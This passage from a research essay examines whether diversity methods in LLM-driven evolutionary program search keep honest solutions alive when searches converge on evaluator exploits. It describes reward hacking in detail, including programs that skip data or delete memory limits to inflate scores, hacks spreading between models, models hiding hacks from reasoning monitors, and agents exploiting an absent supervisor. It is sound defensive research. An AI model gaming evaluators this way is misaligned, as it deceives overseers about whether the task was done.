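One experiment could separate these explanations by comparing four searches with the same prompt, evaluator and budget: a single population, isolated islands, islands with migration, and islands with migration and a MAP-Elites archive. Each search would run with a narrow proposer, such as one model at a low temperature, and with a varied one, such as a mixture of equally strong models. Each combination would be tested at the usual budget and at a hundred times that budget. Some of the problems would require a known stepping stone that lowers the score at first.

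Each explanation predicts a different result.

| If the cause is | Then |
|---|---|
| Too few runs | One ranking emerges and holds across problems and budgets |
| Short budgets | Islands fall behind at first and overtake the single population later |
| Easy problems | Islands and archives help only where the solution needs a stepping stone |
| Variety from the proposer | Islands and archives help the narrow proposer much more than the varied one |

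The experiment needs about 93 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that a method raises the chance of solving a problem from 30% to 50%. At $20 a run, comparing two methods on one problem would cost about $3,700. The longer runs would cost a hundred times as much, so they would have to use cheap models and only one or two problems.

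## Keeping safe alternatives available

So far, islands and archives have been judged by whether they raise scores enough to justify the extra compute. They may also be useful when the top-scoring program gets its score without doing the intended task. A search that keeps only that program has no alternative to fall back on, but a varied collection may still contain a program that does the task.

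The argument for diversity as a safety measure has four premises:

1. Evaluators have flaws that a search can exploit.
2. A search that converges on the highest score will therefore tend to converge on an exploit.
3. A diversity method keeps honest solutions that would otherwise disappear.
4. Someone or something can later recognise an honest solution and choose it.

Published cases support the first two premises well. The best support for the other two comes from robotics, where conditions are more favourable than in most work with language models.

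### Exploits in program search

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems in computer systems. One task was to spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model (sub-networks, only a few of which are used for each token) evenly across GPUs. A candidate program achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In CloudCast, where programs plan cheap routes for copying data between clouds, some programs cut the cost by 90% by leaving out part of the data. In a third task, a program deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without a limit.

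*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) also describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in its AlphaEvolve experiments. One user's program created a new kind of list and redefined its length. A language model reviewed each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the searches.

How often this happens depends on the model. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had a second agent read every program in a circle-packing search. It flagged 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none of the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more. But *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that small models in particular exploit evaluators on hard machine-learning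 tasks, for example by shuffling the sample answer file and submitting it. Both could be right, since a strong model can find subtle flaws and a weak one may cheat because it can't do the task.

The evaluator matters too. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) checked the best program from each of several hundred search runs.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
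|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| CloudCast | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| CloudCast | A plan that understates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Language-model serving | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The zeros occur because the scorers for the two geometry problems check the solution itself. Circle packing is not safe in general, though. Ishibashi and colleagues ran a search without hack detection, and it reported scores above ten billion on a circle-packing problem whose best known score is about 2.636.

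### How an exploit takes over

A rare exploit can still be the best result of a search. In the transaction runs, an exploit scored about 21,000, against about 4,400 for the best legitimate program. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending with an exploit, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit 64% of the time. Oved and colleagues ran three search methods 40 times each, and for two of them the top-scoring program was an exploit. One method appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but the factor fell to 1.02 when they counted only programs that placed all 300 transactions.

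An exploit can take over a run almost completely. In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the exploit's score. In all three affected runs, exploits filled the whole top of the archive. At least one of these runs used OpenEvolve, whose islands and archive did not prevent the takeover.

A search can also find a good program and then lose it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which stored data a language model can discard while processing a long text. At step 1,073, the best program used a promising new kind of rule. The search later dropped that program and ended with an exploit from step 1,264. The researchers had to go back to the earlier program to report it. An archive should make this kind of recovery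 routine.

But exploits do not always ruin a search. Ishibashi and colleagues compared searches that barred flagged programs from becoming parents with searches that did not. With impossible scores removed from the unprotected searches, detection did not improve the best valid score. With GPT-5.2-Codex, both unprotected setups reached 2.63599, while the protected ones reached 2.63599 and 2.63110. This contradicts the paper's claim that detection helped the stronger model, although two runs per setup are too few to settle the question. Exploits may have done little harm because the search picked 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, so valid programs could still become parents.

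Language models can also copy exploits from programs they are shown. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave small open models synthetic documents about a flawed test system, then trained them with GRPO to pass its tests. Other models wrote code after seeing 3, 5 or 10 passing programs that one of the trained models had written for other tasks. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter evaluation.

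| Model that saw the programs | Hacks after seeing 3 | Hacks after seeing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These rates are for the one of two source models that passed on more hacks. Source models that had only read the documents, or had only done the reinforcement learning, passed on almost no hacks.

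Hu and colleagues also let each model's passing programs serve as examples for the next model in a chain. Whether a rare hack spreads depends on

$$R = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}$$

where $k$ is the number of programs shown, $\theta$ is the chance that the model writes a hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and $u$ is its success rate when none is. If a small share $x$ of the programs are hacks, about $kx$ of the prompts contain one. The model then produces hacks at a rate of about $kx\theta$ and passing programs at a rate of about $u$, so the next share is $Rx$. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, $R$ was 3.4 when the hack came with comments justifying it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3. Without such comments it was below 1. As the chains went on, the justifications became more common and more persuasive.

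These experiments used teams of agents, not evolutionary search, but systems such as OpenEvolve also put earlier programs in the prompt, so similar copying is likely in those systems.

### An honest 0.7 against an exploit's 1.0

A diversity method can preserve honest solutions that selection would otherwise remove. Suppose honest solutions score 0.7, exploits score 1.0, and each kind makes up half of a large population. With proportional selection and no mutation, the ratio of honest solutions to exploits shrinks by a factor of 0.7 each generation. After ten generations the ratio is $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$, so the honest share is about 2.7%. In a population of 100, the expected number of honest solutions falls below one after 13 generations.

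Ideal fitness sharing divides each solution's score by the number of solutions of the same kind, so the population settles where both kinds have the same shared fitness. If honest solutions score 0.7, exploits score 1.0, and $h$ is the fraction of honest solutions, then $0.7/h = 1.0/(1-h)$, which gives $h = 0.7/1.7$, or about 41%. Sharing therefore keeps the honest solutions, but it also keeps the exploit at about 59%. If there are several kinds of exploit, each gets its own niche.

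| Selection | Honest share after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Proportional, one kind of exploit | 2.7% |
| Ideal sharing, one kind of exploit | 41% |
| Ideal sharing, five kinds of exploit | 12% |
| Ideal sharing, twenty kinds of exploit | 3.4% |

These shares also depend on placing honest solutions and exploits in different niches. If both fall into the same niche, fitness sharing divides their scores by the same number, and the honest share drops back to 2.7%. Similarly, an honest elite in MAP-Elites survives only if the exploit falls into a different cell.

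GRPO penalizes answers that score just below the best more than proportional selection does. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart they are. In a group of four honest answers and four exploits, each exploit gets an advantage of +1 and each honest answer gets −1, whether the honest answers score 0.7 or 0.99.

Separate runs may be the simplest protection. In transaction scheduling, 117 of the 120 runs ended with a legitimate program as the highest scorer. Keeping the best program from every run therefore left plenty of safe alternatives, and the exploit mattered only to someone who picked the highest score overall. Migration between islands weakens this protection. If each of ten isolated islands has a 2.5% chance of finding an exploit, all ten will almost never end up with one. If migration spreads every exploit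 to all the islands, this happens 22% of the time.

### Robots that switch to a stored solution

Stored alternatives have proved useful in damaged robots. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret (2015) used MAP-Elites to build an archive of about 13,000 gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground. They then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg, without giving it any information about the damage.

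The robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. If the archive predicts 0.30 metres per second and the robot reaches only 0.05, the algorithm lowers its estimate for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for gaits that use the legs in a similar way. It then tries the gait with the highest updated estimate, and stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still expects from any other. The robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes. Many of the useful gaits were slower than the best one on an undamaged robot, so a search for the single fastest gait would have discarded them.

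Other researchers train sets of policies that behave differently but perform nearly as well as the best one. In *One Solution Is Not All You Need* (2020), Kumar, Kumar, Levine and Finn reward simulated robots for varied behaviour only when their return is close to the optimum. When an obstacle appears or a motor fails, the robot tries each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), Zahavy and colleagues maximise the differences between policies while requiring each to earn a set fraction of the optimal reward.

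That requirement works badly if the top-scoring solution is an exploit. A threshold of 90% of the top score would discard the honest solution, which scores 0.7, and keep any number of exploits that score near 1.0. In the transaction runs, keeping the best honest program would have required a threshold of about 20%.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, add a safety test. Their algorithm creates several different policies and uses data from earlier policies to estimate how each would perform. It deploys only those that, with high confidence, will do at least as well as the existing policy. This lets it try several policies with little risk of deploying a bad one. But "safe" here means that the reward will not fall, so an exploit with a high reward would pass the test.

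All these methods had a reliable signal of failure. The damaged robot measured its speed, the method using sets of near-optimal policies had access to the true reward in the changed environment, and the safety test used reward data from earlier policies. Reward hacking removes this signal because the exploit keeps scoring 1.0. Similarly, if the robot's speed sensor gave its highest reading whenever the robot lay on its back, the robot would never try another gait.

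Language models do sometimes get such a signal after deployment. A scheduler that places 3 of 300 transactions fails visibly the first time someone uses it, and its operator could then switch to a stored alternative. Archives are therefore most useful against exploits that fail quickly and visibly in use, if the first failure does little harm. They help less with a hidden security flaw, which might go unnoticed for months.

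### Can a language model choose the honest solution?

Without a visible failure, someone has to recognise the honest solution by other means, such as reading the code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, used GPT-5 as a judge. On unambiguous contest problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program as a hack and missed no known hacks. However, contest programs are short and have clear goals, and other researchers have had less success with judges on larger code bases.

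Hu and colleagues came closer to testing the choice itself. They gave a model four candidate programs for each task, one from an agent trained to hack and three from ordinary agents, along with their code and test results, and the model then wrote a final solution. They analyzed tasks on which the hacking agent's program had passed the flawed tests. When none of the ordinary agents' programs had passed, the final solution was a hack in up to 42.7% of cases, depending on the model. When at least one had passed, the rate was at most 0.9%.

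This is the most encouraging result for the safe-alternatives argument, because the models avoided the hack even though both kinds of program had the same score. But Hu and colleagues did not assign tasks to the two conditions at random. Ordinary agents pass easier tasks more often, and the final model can write an honest solution to an easy task without help. A better test would add or remove the honest candidate on the same task. The result also covers only tied scores, whereas in the 0.7 and 1.0 example the model would have to reject the higher-scoring program.

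Higher scores may well distort the choice. When Hu and colleagues used models to review submissions, most of the models accepted more hacks when shown that a program had passed its tests. Reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable alternative. Of four models trained to hack, two concealed or disguised the hack in about 30% of cases, and the other two did so almost every time.

Once there is reason to distrust a score, it should not be used to choose among the programs that pass the second check. Suppose an archive holds four honest programs and 16 exploits, and every exploit scores higher than the honest programs. The second check is a judge that approves 95% of honest programs and 5% of exploits. Picking the highest-scoring approved program gives an exploit 56% of the time, because any approved exploit outranks all the honest programs. Picking an approved program at random gives an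 exploit only about 15% of the time.

### Objections

Archives preserve exploits as well as honest solutions, as fitness sharing did in the example. An archive can still help if it keeps at least one honest solution that a later check can find, whereas keeping only a top-scoring exploit leaves none to find. But if the search puts stored programs into prompts, a model may copy the exploits before that check.

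Adding honest programs can stop this spread. Hu and colleagues took the setting in which hacks multiplied from one Gemini 3.1 Pro agent to the next and replaced a share of the candidate programs with known honest ones. Their formula predicted that hacks would die out if this share exceeded about 53%. Hacks multiplied with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53%. At 69%, all three chains were free of hacks by the third step. This is good evidence that honest alternatives can protect a group of models, but they had to make up a large share of the candidates, so one honest elite in a large archive would probably not be enough. The researchers also used a stricter evaluator to identify the honest programs.

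A second danger is that programs using the same exploit fill every cell. A program that can interfere with the evaluator can do so whether it uses a loop or recursion, and however much memory it needs. The archive would show many strategies, all with perfect scores and none doing the task. The 69 distinct transaction programs that shared one exploit suggest this is realistic. Keeping several programs per cell, including some that score lower, would delay this but not prevent it.

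A descriptor has to separate honest solutions from exploits, but anyone who already knows how to separate them could simply ban the exploits. A feature can still be informative before anyone knows which of its values are acceptable. If one axis of the archive had been the number of transactions placed, the program that placed 3 would have had a different cell from those that placed 300, even if nobody had thought to require 300. A person looking at the archive would probably have noticed the problem. Running time, files used and behaviour on extra inputs could serve the same purpose, though it is still guesswork whether they would catch an exploit that nobody has imagined.

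Finally, selection favours solutions that the evaluator overrates, just as it favours lucky scores when measurements are noisy. An archive selects in every cell, so it may collect a different error in each. The later check has the same problem if the search can learn from its results, as the model seemed to do with the judge that rewarded diversity in training. The check that chooses the final solution should therefore play no part in the search.

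### Constraints, separate populations and re-evaluation

Archives also have to compete with more direct ways of dealing with exploits.

| Safeguard | What happens to an exploit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings or restricted edits | The program cannot make the change | Designers must know what to protect |
| Ban or penalty | It has no offspring, or training makes it less likely | The search may learn to evade the check |
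| Separate populations | It evolves apart from acceptable solutions | Exploits may become harder to detect |
| Re-evaluation | A stronger check removes it later | The second check may share the flaw |

Hard constraints are the best choice for a known flaw. Cheng and colleagues fixed the load balancer by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In *Progress over Points* (2025), where the goal is to train a language model faster, the test environment overrides any change to the validation data and supplies its own loss function. Cheng and colleagues also found fewer and less subtle exploits when models could make only small edits to marked parts of a program. They recommend allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety, but this brings back some of the risk because a full rewrite can also introduce a very different exploit.

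Penalising exploits during training can do more than banning them. In *Frontis-MA1*, a language-model judge reads each program before it runs and gives suspected exploits a reward of −0.5. If honest failures scored 0, a group of four exploits and four honest failures would give each honest failure an advantage of +1 under GRPO. The update would favour honest attempts even though none had succeeded. However, the model could learn to write exploits that the judge does not recognise.

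An imperfect filter can stop hacks from spreading. According to Hu and colleagues, the filter multiplies $R$ by the acceptance rate for hacks divided by the acceptance rate for other passing programs. With $R = 3.4$, a rare hack declines if the filter accepts hacks less than 29% as often as the other programs. A filter that rejects many honest programs must therefore accept even fewer hacks, and even the verifiers that let almost no hacks through rejected some genuine solutions.

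Evolutionary algorithms can treat solutions that break the rules more gently. Kimbrough, Koehler, Lu and Wood (2008) keep one population of feasible solutions, which satisfy all the constraints, and another of infeasible solutions, which violate at least one. Selection favours higher scores in the first population and smaller violations in the second. Offspring join whichever population matches their own feasibility, so a useful part of an infeasible solution can survive. *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee, Nealen and Togelius, 2018) combines this idea with MAP-Elites to design video-game levels, keeping both populations in every cell.

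Keeping failed programs in a second, infeasible population works well for programs with ordinary errors. When Cheng and colleagues did this, a program that had exceeded a 600-second time limit evolved into one that ran in 2.6 seconds, the best of its run. But if selection in that population favours programs that come closer to passing a hack detector, it could produce exploits that are better at avoiding detection. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to keep suspected exploits out of the second population.

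Re-evaluation takes little computation if it is limited to the leading candidates. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and retested a program only if it would beat the best one that had already passed. This took about six tests per run instead of 200. But the second test has to measure something the first did not. When they reran the CloudCast programs that had understated their price, they got the same false prices. They found the exploit only by comparing the network each program used with the real one.

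Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used a simpler rule on CloudCast. When they read the programs, they found that some located the evaluator's functions and used them to test different answers. Legitimate programs scored up to about 0.01 and exploits usually scored above 0.015, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This rule misses weaker exploits and could remove a real breakthrough. The score is $1/(1+\text{cost})$, so the cut-off corresponds to reducing the cost from about \$99 to \$66, which an excellent legitimate program might do.

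### Open-ended search

Some searches have no fixed goal and are meant to produce new things indefinitely. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that such systems have their own safety problems. These systems are valuable because they produce things nobody specified, but this also makes them hard to predict and control. Tighter control may make a system safer but less creative.

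In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue more urgently that a safety check at the start is not enough, because a system that keeps changing and builds on its own output may drift from what its designers intended. They call for researchers and other groups to develop safeguards alongside the systems.

Both papers offer arguments rather than experimental evidence, but later results make some of their concerns more concrete. In the study by Hu and colleagues, hacks became more persuasive as models passed them on, although nobody had rewarded persuasiveness. But Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the programs in sequential searches usually became more alike over time, so current systems may be more likely to get stuck on one exploit than to produce an endless variety.

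An archive with a fixed grid is easier to supervise than open-ended search because people can inspect each cell and its contents stay within known categories, but it is less able to find solutions outside those categories. A search that invents new categories as it runs would also need new safety checks, which no method described here supplies automatically.

### Tests on reasoning models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole argument directly. Çağatan and Zhao converted small grid games into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each game has an observed reward, which the model receives, and some games also have a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

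In Boat Race, the model is meant to complete laps and gets points for crossing arrows. The trained 7B and 14B models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward close to zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model without this training, completed laps and earned 24 observed and 48 hidden points. Completing laps therefore scored at least as well as the exploit, but the trained models never found that strategy. This is premature convergence in its usual sense, and better exploration could in principle fix it.

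Absent Supervisor is harder. A short path crosses a forbidden square, which the observed reward penalizes only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward penalizes it either way. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Because the exploit earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent, finding the safe path would not be enough. The search would also have to store that path, and the choice to use it would have to be based on something other than the observed reward.

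Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Neither credit for individual steps nor a longer record of past moves helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor. A small entropy bonus had no effect, and one ten times as large made the models incoherent. These failures are evidence against relying on random variation, but the experiments did not test archives or niches. They were also limited by prompts that did not explain the goals of the games. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training, so part of the problem was that the model did not know what to do.

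An archive for Boat Race could use the number of different squares visited as its descriptor. Laps and stepping back and forth would then fall into separate cells, and nobody would have to decide in advance which was better. But the archive would preserve laps only if some model completed one. A larger model might supply the first examples.

EliteReplay preserved strategies during training, but every stored query had passed the same evaluator. Those experiments therefore do not test whether honest solutions survive competition from higher-scoring exploits.

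The CloudCast searches by Sakarvadia and colleagues come close to such a test, because exploits appeared in them and the researchers ran 12 search setups with and without measures to increase variety. The measures barely changed the average best score on CloudCast, which stayed at 0.0097 to 0.0098, but on circle packing the average best score fell from 2.44 to between 2.04 and 2.34. Counting the legitimate programs that survived alongside exploits with and without these measures would show whether variety protects such programs, and whether that protection is worth the lower scores.
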